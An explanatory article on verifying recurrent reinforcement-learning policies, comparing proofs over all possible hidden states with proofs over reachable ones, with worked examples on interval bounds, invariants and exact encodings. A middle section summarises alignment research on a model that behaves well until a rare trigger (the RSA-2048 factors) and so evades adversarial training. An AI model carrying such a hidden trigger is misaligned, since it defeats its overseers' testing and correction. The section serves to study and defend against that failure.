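# Verifying AI policies over all possible internal states or only the reachable ones

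## Policies with memory and the internal states they can enter

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the policy is the trained function that picks the next action. Many policies have a memory, so their choice depends on both the current observation and an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what happened earlier. Anyone proving that such a policy never takes a forbidden action must first decide whether the proof should cover every mathematically possible internal state or only those the policy can enter while running. The two checks sometimes give different results for the same policy, both on whether it is safe and how unsafe it is.

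### Why one observation is not enough

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to cross a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right corner without hitting an obstacle. The grids range from 4×4 to 16×16, with obstacles in about a fifth of the cells. At each step the agent observes only the contents of the adjacent cells. Two cells far apart can have identical surroundings even when the route to the goal goes down from one and right from the other. A policy whose only input is the current observation must behave the same way in both.

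An environment is partially observable when the policy's observation leaves part of the environment's true state undetermined. A policy without memory is then suboptimal in general, as *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) explains, though how much performance it loses depends on the task. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares policies that set drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. Memory made little difference when the policies received the patient's full state. When measurements were incomplete and noisy, the policies with memory did much better, and those without memory often lost their earlier gains later in training.

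The missing information sits in the history, the sequence of past observations and actions. One early remedy was to hand the policy its last few observations together, but *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) points to the obvious gap, that anything older than the window is lost. The full history, on the other hand, gets longer at every step. A recurrent network avoids both problems by squeezing the history into a fixed number of values, its hidden state, and updating them at each step. In the simplest version the update is

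h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)

Here x_t is the current observation and h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step. Training sets the matrices W_x and W_h and the vector b, which then stay fixed. The function σ is simple and nonlinear, and it acts on each number separately. Another layer turns h_t into an action.

Marzari and Marchesini give a toy network in which every quantity is a single number, both weights equal 1, there is no b, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Starting from h_0 = 0, the inputs 1 and then 2 give h_1 = 1 and h_2 = 3. The inputs 2 and then 1 also give h_2 = 3. Different histories can therefore lead to the same hidden state, and from that point on the policy treats them identically.

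The policies in their experiments use a more elaborate network, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. Each new value in a GRU's hidden state is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1. If the old value is also in that range, the average must be too. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves that, with bounded inputs, a hidden state of n values that starts inside the box [−1, 1]^n never leaves it. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) proves the same for a simpler variant of the GRU, with any input. A verifier can therefore limit its analysis to hidden states in that box without any information about the task.

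### What a verifier asks

Testing checks a policy on many individual cases, while verification tries to establish a statement about a whole set of cases at once. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the statement as an implication: if the input belongs to a set X, the output belongs to a set Y of allowed outputs.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gives the classic illustration of the difference between possible and reachable cases in *On the reliability of programs*. He asks how to check that a machine multiplies 27-bit numbers correctly. Trying each of the 2^54 possible multiplications once, at 2^14 per second, would take about 30,000 years, so testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Dijkstra also remarks that the machine will perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its whole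 life.

A hidden state of real numbers can in theory take infinitely many values, so a verifier cannot try them all and calculates with sets instead. Suppose each input to the toy network above may be off by up to 1, so the first lies in [0, 2] and the second in [1, 3]. Then h_1 lies in [0, 2] and h_2 in [1, 5]. If the requirement is that h_2 stays above zero, this one calculation proves it for every pair of inputs in those ranges.

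That example varies the inputs, but for a policy with memory, Marzari and Marchesini fix the current observation o and vary the hidden state h. They combine the policy and the rule it must obey into a function f(h, o) that is positive exactly when the policy avoids the forbidden action. The policy violates the rule if f(h, o) ≤ 0 for at least one h in the set being checked, so the result for the same policy and rule can change with the set.

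### Four sets, one inside the other

The possible states are all the values that the internal state could take mathematically. For a GRU with four units this is the box [−1, 1]^4, whether or not any history leads to a given point in it. The reachable states are those that some real history produces under the trained policy in a stated environment; Marzari and Marchesini call them feasible. The visited states are the reachable ones that somebody recorded in training or testing. Because the exact reachable set is usually unknown, many verifiers work with an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains every reachable state and usually contains others too. The sets nest like this:

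visited ⊆ reachable ⊆ over-approximation ⊆ possible

An over-approximation can include hidden states that no history produces. Suppose a hidden state has two units that both copy the same sensor reading, a number between 0 and 1. The reachable states are the points where the two units agree, which form a diagonal line. The smallest box around that line is the full square, which also includes unreachable points such as (0, 1). If the policy picks the forbidden action at (0, 1), the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, a violation at an internal state that never occurs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write that a key difficulty with recurrent policies is that the standard abstractions cannot distinguish the hidden states that real histories produce from the rest.

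The conclusion a check supports depends on its result and on the set of states it covers. A proof of safety on one set holds for every set inside it, so a policy that is safe on all possible states is safe on the reachable ones, even if nobody knows which those are. If the policy picks the forbidden action at a visited state, the violation is real, and refining the analysis will not remove it. The visited states must be recorded from the finished policy, because hidden states logged earlier in training came from different weights. A violation found somewhere in a box may be spurious, since the policy may never reach that state. A clean result on the visited states proves nothing about reachable states that nobody recorded.

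A verification method is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation keeps a method sound but makes it conservative, so it may reject a safe system or leave it undecided. Liu and colleagues call a method complete only if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. All the methods in their survey are sound, but several give up completeness for speed by approximating how a set passes through the network. This approximation can cause false alarms, as can including unreachable hidden states in the set, so even a check confined to exactly the reachable states could raise one.

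Meyer observes in *Soundness and Completeness* that an analyser can be sound simply by rejecting every program. He holds that a false alarm generally does less damage than a missed error, but also that people abandon a tool that buries its useful warnings under irrelevant ones. The usual measure of how well a tool avoids false alarms is precision, which *In Defense of Soundiness*, published in Communications of the ACM, defines as the degree to which an analysis avoids reporting behaviour that never happens. In software testing, "sound" can refer to the absence of false alarms rather than of missed errors. A talk abstract at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, noted that a sound analysis of a running program is typically one that warns only of true bugs.

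### A case with sixteen states

For example, a policy whose hidden state has four units, each either 0 or 1, has 16 possible internal states. At any step, it may observe an obstacle directly ahead, and moving forward is then forbidden. If the policy moves forward on this observation whenever its first two units are both 1, it does so in states 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The violation rate, which is the share of checked internal states from which the policy picks a forbidden action, is 4 out of 16, or 25%, so the policy counts as unsafe when all possible states are checked.

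The reachable states depend on how the network updates its memory. In one version, each step moves every value one place to the right, and the last value returns to the front. A run that starts at 1000 cycles through 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. None of these is a violating state, so the verdict changes to safe and the violation rate falls to 0%.

In another version, the units switch on one at a time from left to right, in a run that starts at 0000 and lasts three steps. The reachable states are 0000, 1000, 1100 and 1110. Two of them violate the rule, so the policy is still unsafe, and the violation rate rises to 50%.

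| States checked | Moving 1: violating states | Units switching on: violating states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All possible | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Smallest box around the reachable | 4 of 16 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Reachable | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Visited, if the test stops after one step | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The box gives poor results for the moving 1. Each unit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so a box that records only the range of each unit contains all 16 states, and all four violations it finds are spurious. The policy is safe because the units are never on together, but ranges cannot express this because it concerns combinations of units. The test in the last row has the opposite defect. Because it stops early, it finds no violations in either policy, although one of them is unsafe.

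Shrinking the set of states can only remove violations from a yes-or-no verdict. An "unsafe" may turn into a "safe", but a "safe" never turns into an "unsafe". A percentage can go either way, because shrinking the set also takes away harmless states. Write r for the share of possible states that are reachable, p_R for the violation rate among the reachable states and p_U for the rate among the unreachable ones. The rate over all possible states is their weighted average:

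p = r · p_R + (1 − r) · p_U

In both versions r and p are 1/4. With the moving 1, p_R is 0 and p_U is 4/12. With the units switching on, p_R is 1/2 and p_U is 2/12. Restricting the check to reachable states raises the violation rate whenever violations are more common among reachable states than among unreachable ones, and we can't tell whether they are from the overall rate of 25%. All four reachable states could have been violations, which would have made the rate among them 100%.

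The formula implies that p_R is at most p/r, but this bound is useful only when the reachable states make up a large share of the possible ones. Marzari and Marchesini describe the reachable states of a recurrent policy as a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of possible states. Such a surface has no volume, so r is zero and the rate over the whole box does not limit the rate over the surface.

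Always dividing by 16 would keep the percentage from rising and turn the 50% into 12.5%, but that number would mostly measure how small the reachable set is. None of these rates is the chance that the policy fails on a given step, because each counts every state once, no matter how often the policy enters it.

### Reachable for which policy, where, and from what start

Which internal states are reachable depends on the starting state and the number of steps, so it can change even when the trained weights don't. In the example with the moving 1, the safe verdict depends on the starting state. If a faulty reset started the run at 1100, the same update rule would take the policy through 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001, and 1100 is a violating state. In the example with the units switching on, a fourth step would add 1111 to the reachable states and raise the violation rate to three out of five.

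The environment also matters because a hidden state does harm only in combination with an observation. If obstacles appeared only at the first step of a run, the policy whose units switch on would never encounter one in state 1100, and its violations would be unreachable too. A verifier therefore needs the internal states that can occur in the situation it is examining, which may be far fewer than those that can occur at some point in some run.

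Retraining also changes the reachable set, because it alters both the update rule and the actions, which determine what the agent observes next. Marzari and colleagues call the reachable set "highly structured and policy-dependent". A list of reachable states for one policy may not hold for the retrained policy.

In some control papers, the word "feasible" has nothing to do with what a trained policy reaches. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls starting conditions feasible if some policy exists that keeps the system safe from there for all time. Its example is a car that begins at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. The car will lose its grip whatever the policy does, so the situation is infeasible in this sense, although a real car can get into it. The paper trains a network to predict whether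 safety is attainable from given starting conditions. RNN-ProVe, the sampling method of Marzari and Marchesini, also trains a network to judge feasibility, but that network estimates whether a hidden state can occur in a given situation.

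## The case for checking every possible internal state

A proof over every possible internal state cannot miss a state that the policy actually reaches. Retraining or a new environment can change which states are reachable, but a GRU's box of possible states stays the same, so a verifier can specify it before the policy is trained.

The verifier checks one decision at a time. It fixes an observation o and proves that f(h, o) > 0 for every hidden state h in the box. All hidden states of all runs lie in that box, so the policy obeys the rule whenever it observes o, at any step. Marzari and colleagues call this single-decision analysis "step-wise" and point out that standard neural network verifiers can do it without a model of the environment.

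Following a policy through time takes much more information. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) study networks that control a physical system. Their problem definition includes the system's possible starting states, the equations for how it moves, and the range of disturbances it may face. If one of these is wrong, the proof applies to a different system from the one being controlled.

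A proof over the whole box also holds if memory is corrupted or an adversary manipulates what the agent observes, as long as the hidden state's values stay in range. Either can only move the hidden state to another point in the box, which the proof already covers. In the sixteen-state example, a faulty reset to 1100 made a safe policy unsafe, but the check of all sixteen states had already listed 1100 as a violation.

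### Triggers too rare to find

AI alignment researchers arrived at a related position by thinking about failures that no test would trigger. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training then penalises the model for that behaviour. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger repeats an example from his colleague Paul Christiano of a model whose failure this process could miss however long it ran. The model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The adversary can't produce that input without factoring the number, but the model can recognise the factors with one multiplication, and somebody may well publish them after the model is in use.

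Long testing gives weaker evidence than one might expect, even if the model has no hidden trigger and fails at random. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability at every step, with all values of that probability equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). A model that runs for as long in use as it did in training therefore has about a 50% chance of failing at least once.

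Christiano proposes relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then uses tools for inspecting the model's internals to judge how the model would behave in the situation described. As in a check of all hidden states, a failure counts even if nobody can show how the model would reach it. *Latent Adversarial Training*, a post by Adam Jermyn, goes further and lets the adversary edit the model's activations directly.

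Christiano attaches two conditions. If there is a pseudo-input on which the model fails, the adversary must find it easy to come up with one, and it must still be "easy enough" for the model never to fail on any pseudo-input. A larger set of pseudo-inputs makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. At the extreme, the adversary could describe "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". No model can behave well on that pseudo-input, because the description already contains the failure, so Christiano's scheme has to exclude it.

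Hubinger finds it awkward to draw that line by hand and proposes weights instead. For each pseudo-input, he multiplies the probability that the situation arises in use by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does, and uses the largest product as the penalty. Impossible situations then have no weight. But this method requires a well-calibrated estimate of what the model will encounter, which the stricter version did not need. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, later took a similar approach in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on a given distribution of inputs.

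### A box around the reachable states is something else

The boxes used in verification usually don't contain every possible internal state, although papers often call methods that use them conservative, which can suggest that they do. In the standard setup for recurrent networks described by Marzari and Marchesini, the verifier starts from one known hidden state h_0 and assumes that each input lies within a distance ε of a nominal one. It then computes an over-approximation of the hidden states those inputs could lead to. The proof depends on h_0 and on the input ranges, so a corrupted memory or an unexpected input can invalidate it, and the advantages described above don't apply.

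The two practices also include unreachable states for different reasons. A box around the reachable states contains them because the calculation is imprecise, and a better calculation can remove some of them. A check of the whole space includes them on purpose, so even an exact calculation would not remove them.

### How interval bounds lose correlations

Either way, the verifier has to push a box through the network. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out as follows:

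1. Write the range of each input as a midpoint μ and a radius r.
2. At a linear layer Wz + b, the new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Each input is allowed to sit at whichever end of its range pushes the output furthest.
3. At an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), apply the function to the two ends of each range.
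4. Repeat to the last layer and compare the final range with the requirement.

All of this costs about as much as running the network twice.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x). The input and both units before the ReLU have midpoint 1/2 and radius 1/2, so each unit lies in [0, 1] and the ReLU changes nothing. If the next layer adds the two units, their midpoints and radii each sum to 1, which gives the range [0, 2].

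The true sum is x + (1 − x), which is always 1. A sum of 2 would require x to be 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. IBP allows this because after the first layer it keeps only the two separate ranges, which permit the whole square of pairs (h1, h2), as with the two units that copied one sensor reading. If the policy takes a forbidden action whenever the sum exceeds 1.5, IBP can't rule out a violation, although no input causes one.

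Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a toy network that steers a drone away from an intruder. The inputs are the intruder's distance x, in [4, 6], and its angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the steering angle is the first minus the second. The steering angle must be at most 20. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11], which gives a steering angle in [0, 22], so the proof fails. But an angle of 22 would require the intruder to be at distances 6 and 4 at once. The steering angle is actually x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

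Training can partly prevent this. When Gowal and colleagues included the IBP bounds in the training objective, the bounds became fairly tight. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell from a previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. For changes of up to 0.3, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05%.

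However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true requirement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. No training method can therefore remove the problem altogether. The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, because it leaves open how many of the requirements that people care about are of this kind.

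Rounding creates a different gap. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and the verifier may assume a different order from the deployed network's. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) finds that, for this reason, neither IBP nor more refined related methods are sound in practice. The paper is about networks in general, so the caveat applies both to proofs over all hidden states and to proofs over reachable ones.

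### Why the errors grow, and what it costs to shrink them

A verifier that follows the hidden state through time repeats these calculations at every step, starting from the box that the previous step produced. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, and each update rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. The starting states fill a small upright square of radius 0.01. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has √2 times the radius. At the next step the verifier rotates this whole larger box and has to draw an even larger one around it. After eight steps the real states are back in the original square, but the box is 16 times as wide as that square. After fourteen steps the box has a radius of 1.28.

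This is the wrapping effect, which *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) defines as the accuracy lost when a box encloses a set that isn't a box. The dependency problem adds to this loss. A GRU computes each new value as (1 − z) · old + z · candidate, where z is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose z could be anywhere in that range, and the old value and the candidate anywhere in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of z as unrelated, so each term lies in [−1, 1] and the sum in [−2, 2]. One step later the range is [−3, 3]. The real value never leaves [−1, 1], so a box meant to enclose only the reachable states has become larger than the set of possible ones. A verifier can soundly intersect the two, because both contain every reachable state.

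Checking the whole space avoids this growth because it involves only one decision. This is a practical advantage for long runs, apart from how the check affects trust in the memory.

A verifier that follows the policy through time can tighten its bounds by splitting the input range. If we cut the input range of the two-unit network in half, x in [0, 0.5] puts h1 in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0.5, 1], so the sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same range. Four pieces give [0.75, 1.25], and k pieces give 1 ± 1/k. In the drone example, cutting the range of angles in half is enough, because the output then lies in [2, 20] and the proof succeeds. Wang and colleagues prove that finitely many splits can bring the bounds as close as we like to the true range.

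The problem with splitting is the number of boxes it can produce. Halving each unit's range once gives 2^n boxes for n units. Marzari and Marchesini use GRUs with 12 and 32 units, which would give 4,096 and over four billion boxes. Verifiers split only where it seems to help most, but Marzari and colleagues note that the worst case is still exponential.

The other common remedy is linear relaxation, which records how each unit depends on the input. For x in [0, 1], neither ReLU in the two-unit network has any effect, so the verifier can keep the formulas h1 = x and h2 = 1 − x, which sum to exactly 1. In the drone example, the same method gives x + 2y and the exact range [6, 16]. Across the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, linear relaxation removed about 86% of the error of plain intervals. Using it together with splitting, their program proved within 4 hours a property that the solver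 Reluplex had failed to settle in more than 5 days.

Linear formulas are no longer exact when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If that input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines, and the usual upper bound is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the bound at z = 0 is 1/2, while the true value is 0. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) names these gaps and the dependency problem as the two main sources of error in such methods. Other verifiers use more flexible shapes, or polynomials instead of lines. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), the polynomials are tighter but require more computation.

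*Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) gives some idea of how much computing time it takes to verify a system over multiple time steps. It compares methods on three simulated systems controlled by neural networks, with states of two, three and six dimensions. Splitting the starting set took 21 seconds on the first system and 540 on the second, and failed on the third. Linear bounds that span all the time steps at once took 29 seconds on the first system and failed on the other two. Rober's own method, which refines the bounds only where they conflict with a safety constraint, verified the three systems in 3, 9 and 32 seconds. These states are physical rather than hidden, but the boxes that bound them grow for the same reasons.

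This refinement cannot remove a violation at an unreachable state when the verifier checks the whole space. Suppose it checks the full square of pairs (h1, h2), with no record of the x that produces them. However finely the verifier splits the square, one piece contains (1, 1), where the sum really is 2. The violation is spurious only because no history leads to that point, and the verifier cannot determine that from the square alone.

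### Why a policy that needs its memory fails

The most serious problem with the unrestricted check would remain even if every calculation were exact. For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with two corridors that look identical to its camera. The east corridor continues, while the west one ends in a staircase that the camera can't see. The robot records which way it turned in one unit of its memory, m, which is 1 after a turn to the east and 0 after a turn to the west. It moves forward if m is above 0.5 and otherwise turns back. This policy is safe in normal operation.

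Moving forward is forbidden at the top of the stairs. If we check the policy there for all m between 0 and 1, half of those values make the robot move forward, so the policy fails with a violation rate of 50%. But m is always 0 there, so the violation rate over values that actually occur is 0%.

The same thing happens to any policy that uses memory in this way:

1. Two places, A and B, produce the same observation o. Moving forward is safe at A and forbidden at B.
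2. The policy moves forward at A, so there is some internal state h_A for which it moves forward on observing o.
3. The policy's action depends only on the internal state and the observation. It would therefore also move forward at B if its internal state were h_A.
4. A check at B over all possible internal states includes h_A, so the policy fails.

To pass, a policy must never move forward on observing o, whatever its memory holds. More generally, write S(o) for the places that produce observation o, and A(s) for the actions allowed at place s. A policy π passes the unrestricted check at all of these places only if, for every h,

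π(h, o) ∈ ⋂_{s ∈ S(o)} A(s)

In words, the policy's action must be safe at every place that looks like the current one. The policy may still use its memory to choose among the actions that are safe in all those places, but an action's safety can't depend on that memory. In the building, the robot has to turn back in both corridors and never delivers anything to the east side. If no action is safe in all the places that look alike, no policy passes. Christiano's condition that good behaviour must stay "easy enough" then fails because the check combines a place with a memory that contradicts it, which is much the same reason it fails for the pseudo-input he excluded.

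The robot would also fail a check restricted to states that are reachable somewhere in the building, because it enters h_A on every trip east. It would pass only a check limited to the states that occur at the top of the stairs.

The argument applies only where the observation doesn't settle whether an action is dangerous. In the sixteen-state example, the policy observed an obstacle directly ahead, so moving forward was wrong whatever had happened before. A policy can satisfy a rule like that for every possible memory and still use its memory to choose between left and right. For such rules, it is reasonable to require the unrestricted check, and passing it provides a very strong guarantee.

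Someone who favours the strict check could also argue that the robot's 50% is a real warning, because a single wrong number in memory would send the robot down the stairs, and this is worth knowing about a machine that works near people. I think this describes the risk correctly, but it changes the question from whether the policy is safe to whether it would be safe with a faulty memory.

There are two ways to keep most of the guarantee and still let the robot work. One is to check only the memory values that fit the situation, which at the top of the stairs are the values of m that go with a turn to the west. The verifier can check a somewhat wider range, say all values up to 0.4, so that the proof still tolerates moderate corruption. But someone then has to establish that m is below 0.4 whenever the robot arrives there, and this depends on the building, the camera and how the policy updates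 its memory. The verifier can try to prove it with an invariant or an exact encoding of the network, or estimate it from recorded runs. Either way, the proof now depends on the environment.

The other is a fallback controller, which watches the actions the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. If it has only the same camera image as the policy, it can't tell the corridors apart either, so it must block every move forward. Adding a sensor that detects a drop in the floor lets it stop the robot at the stairs without interfering in the east corridor. The policy and the fallback together then pass the check for every value of m, because safety no longer depends on memory.

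The fallback still has to be correct. Marzari and colleagues write that such runtime shields have so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments. If developers have to learn the safety rule from data, they then have a second neural network to verify.

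## The case for proving which internal states are reachable

The delivery robot in the two-corridor building is safe because its memory unit m is always 0 at the top of the stairs. Researchers in formal methods, the field that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines, would exclude other values of m from the check only after proving that they cannot occur there. Their proofs use a model of the environment and treat the environment's state and the policy's internal state as a pair.

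### How invariants remove false alarms

People who verify software met this problem long before anyone verified neural policies. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then keeps adding 2, and x must never equal 7. A verifier that lets x be any integer will raise a false alarm, because a step from 5 leads to 7. The program never reaches 5, and the verifier can rule it out by proving that x is always even. x starts at 0, which is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Since 7 is odd, this proves the program safe for runs of any length.

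The even numbers form an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all starting states and that no step can leave. The requirement "x is not 7" is true in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive because a step from 5 leads to 7. A verifier therefore often has to find a stronger statement than the one it is trying to prove. The stronger statement doesn't have to describe the reachable states exactly. The even numbers include −2, which the program never reaches, but the proof still works.

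According to *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant*, proving a safety property with certainty "demands presenting an appropriate inductive invariant". Finding one can be very hard. In hardware verification, according to *Neural Model Checking* (2024), even small circuit modules can take days, so engineers often check only a fixed number of time steps, with no guarantee for later ones. Early work on recurrent policies also checked only a fixed number of steps.

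### Following a policy exactly for a fixed number of steps

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) remove a recurrent network's loop by unrolling it. They make one copy of the network for each time step and feed the hidden state of each copy into the next. The result is a feed-forward network that takes the whole sequence of observations at once. They prove that it gives the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of that length.

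They then write the unrolled network, the environment and the violation they are looking for as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the network is linear already. The exception is the ReLU, y = max(0, a), which needs a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. The usual encoding is

y ≥ a,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ a + M(1 − δ),  y ≤ Mδ

where M is a number larger than a can ever be in size. Setting δ = 1 forces y = a, and δ = 0 forces y = 0. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Any solution is a complete run from a starting state to the violation, so within the model there are no spurious counterexamples. If there is no solution, no run of that length ends in the violation. The solver never has to list the reachable states, because the constraints already describe them.

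Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a policy with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and after n steps it must lean no more than a small angle to the left. They compared two ways of unrolling. One transforms all the observations at the start and carries the results along, while the other passes each observation on unchanged until the network needs it. For eight steps, the first method produced 11,130 variables, and the solver took 240 to 693 seconds. The second produced 4,970 variables, and the solver took about 0.7 seconds.

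Even the better version grows faster than necessary. At each step, it adds a new unrolled network that covers the whole history so far, so eight steps require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the hidden-state update. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) instead keeps the hidden state as a variable and defines it from the hidden state one step earlier, so eight steps require only eight copies.

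### A network whose output is always zero

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, in work they published in 2025, combine this exact encoding with the much cheaper interval propagation. They illustrate the difference between the two with a small recurrent network. At every step it receives two new inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z_t = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z_{t−1})

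with z_0 = 0. The number z is both the hidden state and the output, and the requirement is that z is at most 2.

Their bound propagation through time applies interval propagation step by step to the network, its memory and the environment together. In the example, y1 lies in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts y1 − y2 in [−2, 1]. The bounds on z then develop as follows:

| Step | Range before the ReLU | Range of z | Is z at most 2? |
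| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] | Proved |
| 2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | Proved |
| 3 | [−2, 3] | [0, 3] | Unknown |

The upper bound rises by 1 at every further step, so the answer stays "unknown" from step 3 on.

But y1 − y2 can only be 1 if y1 is 1 and y2 is 0. For y1 to be 1, x1 must be 0 and x2 must be 1, which makes y2 equal to 1 as well. The exact encoding captures this because both formulas refer to the same x1 and x2. If x2 is at least x1, the difference is (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x1. If x2 is smaller, y1 is 0 and the difference is −(x1 + x2). Neither can be positive. Since z starts at 0 and nothing can increase it, it is exactly 0 at every step.

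The intervals are still useful because they make the exact problem smaller. They show that x1 + x2 is never negative, so the ReLU in y2 has no effect and the solver can drop its switch. Three steps of this network have nine switches, and removing three of them cuts the number of on-off combinations from 512 to 64. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti use this technique, called adaptive splitting, throughout their experiments. The result stays exact because the technique removes a switch only when the bounds fix its position.

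### Proofs that cover every later step

We could easily extend the calculation for z to all later steps because we saw that the difference is never positive. A verifier has to find such an argument automatically.

In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz did this by choosing the form of the invariant in advance. They bounded each hidden value by a multiple of the time step, such as z_t ≤ a·t, and searched for a value of a that works. The verifier assumes that the bound holds at one step and checks that it still holds at the next, so it analyses a network of the same size whether the run lasts ten steps or a thousand. In the z example, a = 0 passes if the verifier calculates the step exactly, which proves the requirement for every step. With plain intervals, the verifier could only justify a = 1, which proves the requirement for two steps.

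Hosseini and Lomuscio use the requirement itself as the candidate invariant. Their algorithm collects every action the policy might take while the environment stays in the permitted region, then checks that none of those actions leads out of the region from any point in it. If the check succeeds, the system is safe forever. If it fails, the policy may still be safe, because it may never take an action at a point where that action leads out.

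Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) search for an invariant from two directions. Here, e(S) is the set of states the system can reach in one step from S, where each state again combines the environment with the hidden state.

The outward search starts with the set of starting states, I_0, and computes I_1 = e(I_0), I_2 = e(I_1) and so on. If one of these sets contains a violation, the policy is unsafe. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, later steps cannot add new states, and the union is exactly the reachable set.

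The inward search begins with all possible states, M_0, and computes M_1 = e(M_0), M_2 = e(M_1) and so on. Each set lies inside the one before it, and after t steps the system must be in M_t, wherever it started. Once M_t contains no violations, the system is safe from step t onwards. By then, the outward search has checked the earlier steps.

On the z network, the outward search succeeds after one step. It starts with z = 0, and one step gives z = 0 again, so the set is complete. The inward search never succeeds. Suppose the possible values of z run from 0 to 10. The inputs x1 = x2 = 0 leave z unchanged, so every value up to 10 remains after any number of steps. More accurate calculation would not help, because the network would keep a 10 in memory if it ever had one.

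The inward search therefore works best on policies whose old memories fade. When it succeeds, it proves more than the outward search, because the result doesn't depend on the starting state. If a fault scrambles the memory mid-run, the system is back in the safe set after t steps, provided that M_0 contained the scrambled state, but it isn't guaranteed to be in the safe set before then.

Neither search is guaranteed to finish. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti prove that the general problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every policy and environment in finite time. The problem is decidable when the number of steps is fixed. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite an earlier proof of undecidability for policies without memory, which covers a richer class of requirements, so memory isn't the only reason for the difficulty. In practice,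 the user sets a maximum search depth and accepts that the answer may be "unknown".

### Results on three control tasks

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti train recurrent policies on standard simulated tasks and limit each verification run to 10,000 seconds. Their program runs bound propagation first and uses the exact encoding if that fails.

In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The pole's angle must stay within a limit, and the cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre, forever. The angle limits tested were 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees, and the maximum search depth was 9. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed at all four limits, and the program found each violation in under 3 seconds. A policy with two layers of 16 units passed at all four, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds.

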